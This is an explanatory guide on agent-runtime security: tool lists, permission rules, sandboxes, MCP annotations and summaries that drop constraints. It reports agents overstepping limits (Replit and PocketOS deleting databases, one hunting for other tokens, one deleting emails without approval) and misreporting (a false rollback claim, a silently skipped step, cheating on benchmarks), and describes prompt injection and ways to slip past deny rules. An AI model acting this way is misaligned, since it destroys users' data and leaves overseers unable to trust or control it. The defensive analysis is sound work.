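# Runtime controls for AI agents: limiting tools and files, confirming actions and keeping evidence of the work

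## How an agent runtime turns a model's requests into actions

An AI agent combines a language model with tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a payment service, and works through a task over many steps. The model only produces text. A separate program, the agent runtime (many developers call it a harness), reads that text, runs the tools the model asks for and returns the results. Developers have to use the runtime for most of the work of limiting what an agent can reach, making some actions wait for a person's approval and recording what the agent did.

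In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for companies that sell software by subscription. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production systems (the ones real users depend on). The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the records were real but the app was a demo, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

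According to SaaStr's own account, Replit's platform used one database for both development and live data, so the agent had direct access to the live records throughout. The agent changed code during the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr concluded that nothing in Replit's architecture could enforce a freeze, so in effect it was only a request to the model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that the deletion "should never be possible", and announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. That separation changes what the agent can reach, regardless of its instructions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the loss to an over-broad sandbox configuration, but the accounts from SaaStr and heise online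 suggest the simpler explanation that the platform had no separate database to confine the agent to.

### One cycle of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a tool list and a series of messages. Each entry in the tool list names a tool, describes it in ordinary language and lists the arguments it accepts. The entry for the shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine, has fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit. The messages tell the model which folders it may write to, when to ask for permission and which directory it is in, and they end with the user's request.

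The model can answer with a message to the user or with a tool call. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to the project's README file, and the model returns a call that names the shell tool, gives the command `cat README.md` (print this file) and carries an identifier. Nothing has run on the machine yet. The runtime decides whether to allow the call. If it does, it runs the command, adds both the call and its output to the prompt under the same identifier, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model answers without a tool call.

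Other products work the same way. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes each cycle of its Copilot command-line agent as exactly one call to the model, with the full conversation history sent every time. The model therefore works only from its training and the text the runtime supplies. Codex gives each message a role and ranks the roles by priority, but the user's request and the contents of a stranger's file still reach the model in one sequence of text.

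A short request can set off a good deal of activity. In a session worked through in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model calls for a test run, which shows three failures. It reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. That makes five tool calls, none of which the user spelled out, and a larger task can involve dozens. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on the number of cycles or on spending unless the developer adds one. (Vocabulary varies here. Anthropic calls each cycle a turn, while Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the agent's final answer.)

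Joshi (2026) concludes in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that, for security, a runtime should treat the model as untrusted because its reply is "a request, not a decision". Joshi also treats as untrusted tool and web content, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts work when nobody is there. All of these are data until the runtime's permission layer has ruled on them.

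### Where the runtime can apply control

Between the prompt and the returned result there are five points at which a developer can intervene.

1. Before the model sees a tool. The runtime writes the tool list, so it can leave a tool out. The model then has no direct way to call it, although a general tool such as a shell may offer another route to the same effect.

2. Before a call runs. The runtime now holds the tool's name and its exact arguments. It can apply permission rules, which allow the call, deny it or ask, and it can pause for a person's answer. Anthropic also lets developers attach their own code at this point, called a hook, which can allow, deny, ask, defer the call until later or alter its arguments.

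3. While the call runs. A sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces, can limit the files and network addresses a command reaches, and the runtime can cut off a command that takes too long. Either can cover less than it seems to. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool. Tools from outside servers, which connect through a standard called MCP (Model Context Protocol), have to enforce their own limits. Joshi, testing a runtime of his own called Crewroom, found that in one mode it reported a command as timed out after three seconds while the command ran on and finished its work, holding the turn open for 45 seconds.

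4. Before the effects become final. The runtime can hold changes apart from the real files or systems until someone accepts them, an arrangement known as staging. Code lends itself to this, because an edit on a separate branch leaves the main version alone. A payment or an email has no such interval unless somebody builds one in.

5. Afterwards. The runtime can write an audit record, restore an earlier state, and inspect a result before the model receives it. A working backup is what rescued Lemkin's data.

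A refusal at the second point does not end the task. The model receives the rejection as the result of its tool call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. This is often what the user wants, but it also means that blocking one command achieves little if another command does the same thing.

Developers already use several of these controls. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users configure boundaries such as permitted directories, 15 ask for approval during the run and 14 accept policies from the user. The last figure probably overstates how much enforcement there is because, according to the study, production systems usually take policies in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret and obey them. Like SaaStr's freeze, such a policy fails if the model doesn't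 follow it.

### Four reasons for a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature that lets the company's coding agent run with fewer approval requests, and gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

The first is overeager action, in which the agent understands and pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log of such cases, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Overeager action is hard to catch because each step looks like ordinary problem-solving.

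A much more damaging case followed the same pattern in April 2026. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that a coding agent, trying to "fix" an issue it met during a routine task, had wiped a company's data without human approval. Techzine, citing the founder of the company, PocketOS, reported that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy kept for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It used an access token intended for a limited function, but the token carried broad permissions on the company's cloud platform. The deletion also removed all the available backups.

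In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It takes a shared resource for a test one, or somebody else's branch for its own. One entry in Anthropic's log seems to be an example. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, even though it could have been a colleague's.

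In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in a file, a web page or a tool's output that redirects the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. This works because the agent loop puts whatever a tool returns into the next prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send the project's secrets to a web address "for validation".

The remaining possibility is that the model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

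Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action. This seems right for any single tool call. A command that deletes a branch has the same arguments whether the cause was zeal, confusion, an attacker or a hidden aim, so the runtime cannot tell the cause from the command. The cause does affect how much a developer can rely on instructions. Clearer wording may well prevent an honest mistake, but it is a much weaker defence against planted text that competes with it, and there is little reason to expect it to restrain a model with other goals. The list also covers only actions that go against the user's wishes, so it leaves out harmful actions that a user deliberately requests.

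Real incidents do not always fit a single category. Replit's agent said afterwards that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, but that explanation deserves little weight because it is only more output from the model that was wrong about the rollback. The facts would fit overeager action, but they would also fit an honest mistake, since the development and live databases were the same. The PocketOS incident looks like a mixture, because the agent overstepped its task and had a token that allowed far more than the token's purpose suggested.

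### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, examines how a computer with many users should control what each user can do. Two of the eight design principles in its opening section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, apply directly to an agent runtime.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the list of suspects when someone misuses a privilege. In an airline example from the same section, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but only the agent who boards the flight can print the full passenger list. The PocketOS token broke this principle because its permissions went well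 beyond its intended function.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an airline clerk, because a clerk's duties are known in advance, while an agent discovers much of its job along the way. Wang and colleagues argue that a user therefore cannot specify every permission before the task begins, so no fixed set of upfront permissions can be a complete solution. This is a fair objection to relying on upfront limits alone, but a weak reason to omit them, since some permissions are plainly unnecessary from the start. Lemkin's agent, for example, could have built an app without permission to delete live customer records.

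Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For an agent, the principle covers every call to every tool. Sandboxing only the shell does not satisfy it if the agent can reach the same data through unchecked calls to an outside server.

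Saltzer and Schroeder did not count features "usable only for mistake prevention" as protection. An instruction in a prompt is one of these features, because it may prevent an accident but will not stop a program or person determined to get past it.

### The running example

Suppose an online shop keeps its software in a repository, a folder of code with a full history of changes. The code that handles refunds has a bug, so a developer asks a coding agent to fix it and open a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that other people can review before merging it into the main version.

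The repository contains a `.env` file, which developers use to hold settings and passwords that a program needs when it runs. This one contains live keys, which are credentials that the shop's real services accept. Any person or program that reads the file can use them.

The developer could give the agent three tools.

| Tool | Use in this task | What else it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Search the code, edit files, run the tests | Any file the agent's account can read, including `.env`, and any network address open to the machine |
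| Code-hosting tool | Push a branch and open the pull request | Whatever else its credential permits, such as other branches |
| Refund tool | See how a refund behaves | Real payments to real customers |

The developer has not yet decided which of these tools to provide, and has set no permission rules, sandbox or approval requests.

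## Choosing which tools the agent can see

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes how tools from MCP servers reach the model. The application asks each server for its tools, adds the server's name to each tool's name, and sends the whole set to the model with the user's request. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments using only each tool's name, description and argument schema (the arguments it accepts). The model doesn't see the tool's code, so a tool named `check_order` that also cancels the order would look harmless.

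### Absent, refused or usable

A developer can leave a tool off the list the model sees, list it but have the runtime block calls to it, or list it and let it run. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime in which registering a tool makes it visible to the model, and a separate check determines whether each call may run.

A deny rule can block a tool or hide it, depending on the product. In Docker's agent runtime, it blocks the tool and returns an error to the agent, according to Docker's *Permissions*. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, denying every use of a tool removes it from the model's view, as Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues found in *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents. A rule can also have no effect because the runtime has already removed the tool. According to *AuthorityLens* (2026), the plan mode of Gemini CLI, Google's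 coding agent, removes the shell before the runtime checks its permission rules, so a rule that says to ask before running a shell command leaves no call for anyone to approve.

If a task never needs a tool, it is better to leave the tool out, which shortens every request and avoids failed calls. Refusing individual calls suits a tool that the agent may use only in some cases, and the model can report the error. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) ran 16 systems on 136 business-software tasks that restricted certain tools or arguments. In 57.4% of the 2,176 runs, a restricted tool was on the model's list at some point, though this includes tools with a legitimate use under other arguments. In one task, the user asked to cancel an appointment when this was prohibited, and all 16 systems started with the cancelling tool on their lists. They called it 19 times in total, and only the ownership check in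 the software behind the tool stopped them.

Leaving a tool off the list doesn't by itself prevent its use, because a model can write a call to a tool it has never seen listed. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a test in which the tool for placing stock orders was missing from the list given to xLAM-2-8b, a small model trained for tool use. The model called it anyway, with correct arguments. When the test restored the tool one turn later, the model ordered again and created a duplicate, so the first call had evidently gone through. In 92.3% of 78 audited failures where a tool was missing, this model had called the missing tool. Larger models may do this less often, but the runtime should still refuse any tool name that is not on the current list, which is a simple check to add. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) tested this in OpenHands, another open-source coding agent,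 by adding an arithmetic tool during a session and then removing it. OpenHands carried out 12 of 13 attempted operations and refused the call to the removed tool. A report containing the tool's earlier result stayed in place, because removing a tool stops later calls but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones.

### What a long list costs

The runtime resends the tool list on every cycle of the agent loop, so a long list adds expense and delay throughout the task. At the payments company PayPal, more than 2,000 tools took up 140,200 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026). That would fill 70.1% of a 200,000-token context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, before the user typed anything.

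*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports much longer tool definitions. Its 120 tools for managing cloud networks took between 56,000 and 166,000 tokens, depending on the model. That is roughly 470 to 1,400 tokens per tool, compared with fewer than 100 at PayPal, so a developer should measure the list in tokens instead of counting its entries. With those 120 tools, Alibaba's Qwen3-MAX needed more than 100 seconds to choose one and fill in its arguments. As lists grew, the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

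The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) compared showing all 100 tools at every step with showing only the tool the next step required. With one tool visible, the agent completed 99% of tasks, more than with the full list, and used 2,405 tokens per task instead of 24,569. This method depends on knowing which tool must come next, which is hard when fixing a bug. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) used a ranking program to pick a shortlist for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time from shortlists of varying length, and 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools.

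Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, found a much smaller effect. They gave 14 models 31 tasks, first with only the relevant tools and then with 128 tools in view. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, which is less than one task per model, and four models did better with the long list. The probable explanation is that Patel and colleagues added tools from unrelated subjects, whereas one pool that Repantis and colleagues used contained near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. For recent models, a few easily confused tools may well do more harm than a hundred irrelevant ones. Long lists look more harmful in older results. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro used tools less often and less accurately when it saw all 158 tools instead of a set filtered for the application in use.

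### Fixed lists and tool search

The simplest arrangement is a fixed list of tools for each task or role. A person can read the list in advance, and it is the same on every run. Pi, a deliberately small coding agent, has seven built-in tools and shows four by default. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, has 69 and shows a different selection on each platform. With a fixed list, however, an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a tool it wasn't given.

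A runtime can also choose tools separately for each task. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a separate model call to read the issue the coding agent will fix, along with the names and descriptions of candidate tools, and mark each tool to load or drop. The model is instructed to drop a tool only when confident that the issue will not need it. This selection is meant to save money. It would have an obvious flaw as a security measure, because whoever wrote the issue influences which tools the agent receives. Such a selector should therefore only shorten a list that a person has already approved.

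Any shortlist can omit the tool the agent needs. In one test by Repantis and colleagues, a fixed shortlist of five tools from a registry of 3,251 contained the right one for only 64.7% of requests. Tool search avoids this by letting the model look for tools as it works. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) gave its agent one function to find tools matching a text query and another to call any tool it found. Codex has a similar search tool. Hermes switches to search when tool descriptions from outside servers and plugins would fill more than 10% of the context window. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search is on by default, so only tool names and server instructions load at the start, although *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists exceptions such as older models.

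Tool search saves tokens but does not reduce what the agent can do, since the model can call any tool it finds. The handbook therefore still advises removing unneeded servers, for security and clarity. When every call passes through one general calling function, as in Hermes and *TheMCPCompany*, permission rules have to check the name of the tool being called through it. Otherwise, approving that function once would approve every tool in the catalogue.

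### A general shell or narrow tools

*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) describes the trade-off between giving a model a shell and giving it a catalogue of narrow tools. A shell lets the model do many things in one step, but it can run arbitrary code, so the developer must control what it runs and can access. A catalogue exposes only functions that the developer has authorised, but is slower when the model calls them one at a time. A compromise is to let the model write a small program that calls the narrow tools, inside a restricted environment with no shell. Patel and colleagues found that 11 of their 14 models were at least as accurate when writing such programs as when making ordinary tool calls. Three older OpenAI models were 20 to 27 points less accurate because they wrote line breaks incorrectly. The experiment ran the programs in an ordinary shell, so it supports the accuracy of this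 approach but did not test its safety.

Removing an agent's narrow tools does very little to limit it if it keeps the shell. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) found in a coding-agent session that the shell could still produce the same effects after the named tools for jobs such as writing files and using the network were removed. Removing these tools can also make the agent's work harder to supervise, because a call to an editing tool shows a file and a change, while a shell command can bury the same change in a script. Claude Code's prompt tells the model to prefer dedicated tools because they help the user "better understand and review your work".

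Separating tools that read from tools that write is more useful. The runtime can then allow reads outright and ask before writes. If one tool does both, the runtime has to inspect the arguments of every call to it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub's agentic workflows run their MCP server in read-only mode, send writes through a separate job with its own permissions, and use an allow-list to decide which tools an agent sees. Running writes in a separate job matters more than giving the tools separate names, since the job can keep write permission away from an agent that reads strangers' text.

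### Fewer tools for sub-agents

Many runtimes let an agent start sub-agents, which are separate model loops that each handle part of the task. A sub-agent usually has a narrower job, so it should get a shorter list of tools. Barbaste and colleagues found that runtimes vary widely in which tools they give sub-agents. Hermes gives a sub-agent no tool that its parent lacks and also withholds six others, including those for starting more agents, asking the user questions and writing to memory. Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, lets an agent delegate only to an exploring profile, which prevents a sub-agent from gaining write access by accident. Claude Code's coordinator mode limits its workers to 16 tools, but these include two shells and a file editor, so the shorter list does little to limit what they can do. Gemini CLI's built-in generalist sub-agent gets every registered tool.

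*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) makes the narrowing enforceable by requiring a signed permit for each call, which covers a particular action and resource. A parent agent can pass on a permit only for the same action and resource, and that permit cannot allow more calls or last longer than the parent's own. A gateway verifies the chain of signatures before the tool runs. A message from one agent to another does not grant permission. In controlled tests, the system blocked every unauthorised action that agents attempted and allowed all the legitimate ones.

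### MCP and its annotations

Eight of the eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* accept tools from MCP servers. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), dated 28 July, a client sends a `tools/list` request and receives an entry for each available tool. The server may vary this list according to the client's credential, for example by offering only reading tools to a client with read-only access. It must not vary the list according to the connection or earlier requests over it, so it cannot reveal extra tools because the agent has called another one first. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that servers should keep their tools in a consistent order so that clients can reuse stored prompts. A consistent order may also steady the model's behaviour, since shuffling the tool descriptions in *OSWorld-MCP* substantially affected performance.

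A server can attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves. The maintainers explained the four main ones in a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed when missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False |
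| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | True |

The defaults are the most cautious values, although many servers omit annotations and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. All four annotations are only hints. A server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it cannot trust. A reasonable answer is that a client can tighten its controls in response to any hint, but should relax them only if the hint comes from a trusted server. Docker's runtime, for example, labels tools with a read-only annotation as safe, and two of its stricter modes, balanced and restricted, run safe calls without asking. A tool falsely annotated as read-only would therefore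 run without confirmation in both modes unless a deny rule named it.

Annotations also describe one tool at a time, but much of the danger comes from combining tools. The maintainers cite what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's planted instructions, collect the data and send it out, even if each tool looks reasonable alone.

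### Extensions and descriptions that change

Some extensions do more than add tools. A Pi extension can block calls, alter their arguments and rewrite all the text that the model receives, and an OpenCode plugin can rewrite tool definitions. Installing one is closer to changing the runtime than to adding a tool, and it requires as much trust as a change to the runtime would. Codex has a tool that lets the model ask to install a plugin during a conversation. A developer who wants a fixed list of tools should leave that tool out.

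Approving a server covers only the tool descriptions it had that day. The server can revise them later, and a revised description can contain a prompt injection, which the model reads even if it never calls the tool. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* compares tool definitions with a saved baseline and grades the severity of any difference. A developer can do much the same by storing the approved descriptions and withholding any tool whose description changes until someone has read the new version. A remote server can also change what a tool does without changing its description. Comparing descriptions won't catch this, so the limits on the tool's credentials have to cover it. Two servers may also both offer a tool called `search`. The developer should assign prefixes to distinguish them rather than rely on the names servers give themselves, which, according to the specification, are not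 necessarily unique.

The project's own prompt can conflict with the tool list. If it tells the agent to check every fix with a tool that the runtime refuses, the model may waste calls or try to run the check through the shell instead. When *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed tools from agents to measure the tools' effect, it also removed the related prompt instructions, and a developer should do the same. It is also worth telling the model which tools are missing and asking it to report any step it cannot do. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, a user asked the small model Qwen3-8B to fill a car's tank and start the engine when the refuelling tool was absent. The model started the engine without mentioning that it had skipped the refuelling.

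### The tool list for the refund bug

The developer settles on a fixed list for fixing the refund bug.

| Tool | Decision |
|---|---|
| Shell | Keep, to search the code and run the tests |
| File reader and file editor | Add, so that each edit appears as a separate, readable call |
| Code-hosting tool | Offer pushing a branch and opening a pull request; leave out merging and deleting branches |
| Refund tool | Replace with a test version that moves no money |

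Replacing the shell with a narrow tool that only runs the tests would add little safety, because the agent can edit the tests and a test can run any code. The agent would also lose its most flexible way of investigating the bug. It therefore keeps the shell, and other controls have to limit what the agent can do with it.

For this task, the agent needs to know how refunds behave, and it can learn that from a test version of the refund tool connected to the payment provider's test account. The real tool would add only the risk that the agent pays an actual customer while checking its fix. The developer names the replacement `refund_test`, gives it a test key and deletes references to the old tool from the project's instructions.

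Real refunds are still possible because the shell can use the live keys in `.env` to reach the payment service. The agent also has all three parts of Willison's trifecta if it reads bug reports from strangers. Leaving out the refund tool stops the agent from calling it by mistake, but preventing refunds through the shell requires limits on files and network access. A sub-agent that only searches the code doesn't need the shell, but its file reader must also be blocked from opening `.env`.

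Before the run, the developer prints the runtime's list of registered tools, then calls the old refund tool by name with made-up order details. The runtime should report that no such tool exists.

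## Writing rules that the runtime enforces on every call

Suppose the shop's repository has an instruction file for coding agents that includes the line "never issue a refund above £50". The runtime puts this line in the prompt, and the model will probably follow it, but the line can't stop the call if the model tries to issue a £500 refund anyway. A permission rule can stop it because the runtime checks each tool call against the rule before running it, so the result doesn't depend on what is in the model's context or how the model interprets it. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the runtime allows.

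### How many written rules a runtime can enforce

Developers often write security rules as instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code gives to the model. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) asked how many of these rules Claude Code could enforce with its existing settings. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files from GitHub in August 2026 and extracted the 4,661 lines or sentences that contained a word such as "must", "never" or "only". A language model then judged whether breaking each one could harm security or privacy, and whether a documented control, such as a permission rule or a sandbox setting, could enforce it without extra code. The model marked 870 of them as security rules and found a control for 144 of those, or 16.6%.

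Two security practitioners also labelled a sample of 180 candidates, without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The strict standard required a control to cover the whole rule: the action, its target, the condition that makes it wrong and the person who must approve it. Only 4.4% of the security rules had a match by that standard (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7%). Yan therefore puts the share at about 4 to 16%, and most of the spread comes from how a match is defined. For example, "Never commit secrets" fails the strict test because a permission rule can match a command or a path but not the contents of a commit.

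Developers can probably achieve more than the strict figure suggests. Yan does not count a control that would also block many safe actions, but a developer may be happy to give up those actions. For example, no control exactly matches the rule "Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release", but a developer who publishes releases by hand can deny the agent that command. Teams may also enforce rules through their own scripts or automatic checks on submitted code, which the study did not examine.

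The sample provides little evidence about large, established projects, because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance, and 58% of the repositories had no stars. When a practitioner read 50 of the files in full, the word search had found only 66.3% of their security rules. On a second collection of files, the model's estimate was 25.1% instead of 16.6%. The exact percentage therefore deserves little weight, but in every estimate, most written security rules have no matching control.

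A developer can't tell from a rule's wording whether a runtime control matches it exactly. "Do not run `rails credentials`" has an exact match because a deny rule can block that command. "Never log passwords" is worded just as firmly but has no exact match.

### Rules that disappear from a long session

When a session approaches the limit of the context window, most runtimes have a model summarise the work, then discard the conversation and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. A rule that the user typed only once is lost unless the summary repeats it.

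*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that could read and delete email would still follow a user's instruction after compaction. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, which is still too many for a rule that should always hold.

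Across a larger set of tests, mostly of fairly small models with openly available weights, the summaries kept 17% of users' constraints on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on long programming tasks, one of which came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, even though the models were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist.

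Summaries seem to preserve constraints better in ordinary use. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of the constraints users had given. However, they lost 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of the requirements about what to build. This is probably because a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what it must not touch. It is less clear how much harm these losses do. In the programming tasks, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing the rules in a summary can't explain why they began.

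As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had a small model copy constraints from the user's messages into a separate list, which they added to each summary. The list kept more than 90% of the constraints. This is worth doing for preferences that no permission rule can express, but the model still has to obey the list. A permission rule doesn't have this problem, because the runtime stores it outside the conversation.

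### Sorting a written rule

Yan groups the rules that have no matching control by the reason they lack one. Readers could use these categories to review an instruction file line by line.

1. Break the rule into its action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong and the person who can approve it.
2. Look for a built-in control that covers all of these. If the closest control blocks more than the rule requires, decide whether the agent needs any of the extra actions for its task.
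3. If no control fits, check whether the runtime can get the facts that the rule depends on. If it can't, either record those facts somewhere a program can read them or have a person confirm the action.
4. If the facts are available and the rule has a clear yes-or-no answer, write a coded check. In Claude Code this can be a hook.
5. If applying the rule takes judgement, leave the decision to a person or an automatic reviewer, and keep the sentence in the instructions as advice.

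The shop's instruction file might sort as follows.

| Rule in the file | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| "Do not merge pull requests" | Built-in control: leave out the merging tool and deny it by name |
| "Refund at most £50, and only to the account that paid" | Coded check on the amount and the account |
| "Never commit secrets" | Coded check: a scanner that reads each change before the commit |
| "Change refund limits only if finance has agreed" | The runtime lacks the information, so a person confirms |
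| "Give reviewers no more customer detail than they need" | Judgement |

Coded checks may be the most common way to enforce a rule. Yan's model put 446 of the 870 security rules in that group, although nobody verified its labels. It makes sense to keep an instruction after writing a rule that enforces it, because a model that still has the instruction will waste fewer calls on actions the runtime blocks.

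### The order in which rules apply

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If a developer denies every command that starts with `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, and allows `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files, the runtime still blocks `aws s3 ls`. To make an exception, the developer has to narrow the deny rule. This can be inconvenient, but it means nobody can override a deny rule by adding an allow rule somewhere else.

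When no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before running most shell commands, but a fixed set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, normally runs without a prompt. A developer who wants to be asked about one of these has to add a rule for it.

If a hook returns "allow", a matching deny rule still blocks the call and a matching ask rule still prompts the user. Anthropic documents an exception for mods, which are extensions that can answer permission checks. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a login from an Anthropic Team or Enterprise plan, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block. Anyone who relies on deny rules should therefore know which mods are on the machine.

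It also matters who can edit the rules. Claude Code reads settings from four files, according to Anthropic, and an organisation can also deliver managed settings. Users can't override managed settings, so a rule that has to hold for everyone belongs there.

OpenAI makes a similar division in its own use of Codex. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) published parts of its configuration. A file called `requirements.toml` holds limits that administrators set and users cannot override, such as a requirement that Codex always work inside a sandbox. A separate file contains rules for individual commands. The first of them, without its written justification, is:

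```
prefix_rule(
  pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
  decision = "allow",
)
```

This rule lets Codex run `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display pull requests on GitHub, outside the sandbox and without asking. It does not cover `gh pr merge`, because the pattern specifies the subcommands as well as the program. A second rule allows the `get`, `describe` and `logs` subcommands of `kubectl`, a tool for managing software on a cluster of machines.

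Both rules cover only commands that read data, which is a sensible start, but `kubectl get` can also retrieve passwords stored on the cluster if the user's account has access to them. A company that copied the second rule would first need to check what its developers' accounts can read.

### Why matching command text is weak

Rules for shell commands match the text of a command, but a shell accepts many ways of writing the same command. A rule that denies `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. A rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub can fail when the command puts an option before the address, stores the address in a variable or follows a redirect to another site.

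A runtime can deal with some of these variations. Claude Code splits compound commands and checks each part, and it ignores common wrappers such as `timeout`. Its deny rules still miss some ways of starting a program, such as by its full path or through a second shell. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the usual form of a command and is not a security boundary around the program.

Allow rules have the opposite weakness, because they often permit more than the developer intended. For example, `devbox run *` permits any command that follows `devbox run`, including one that deletes files, though the developer may have meant only to allow use of a development environment. Even a rule that allows only the shop's exact test command can permit too much, because the agent can edit the tests.

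Command patterns still help catch honest mistakes and reduce the number of approval requests. They protect much less against planted instructions or an overeager agent that looks for another way after a refusal. Firm limits on the shell have to come from the sandbox and the credentials that shell commands can use.

### Why access to a tool does not authorise every call

Tools with separate, named arguments are easier to control. A refund call, for example, has separate fields for the amount and the account, so a program can check each value without interpreting shell code. Claude Code's permission rules can match an exact argument value or a wildcard, but they cannot compare an amount with a ceiling. The runtime also skips argument rules for MCP tools in a settings file. A refund limit therefore needs a per-call check written in code.

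*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that popular software for building agents does not, by default, check whether a particular call is acceptable given its values. Putting a tool on the list of allowed tools settles only whether the agent can use it at all. If the runtime checks only that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types, it will accept a £500 refund to a stranger.

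Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. For example, a customer-support agent with a refund tool becomes a confused deputy if it reads an attacker's message and sends a refund to the account named there, even though the attacker has no access to the payment system.

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The first two are general frameworks for building agents, and the third connects agents to the payments company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a fixed check that runs before the tool, examines the actual argument values and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

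| Product | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
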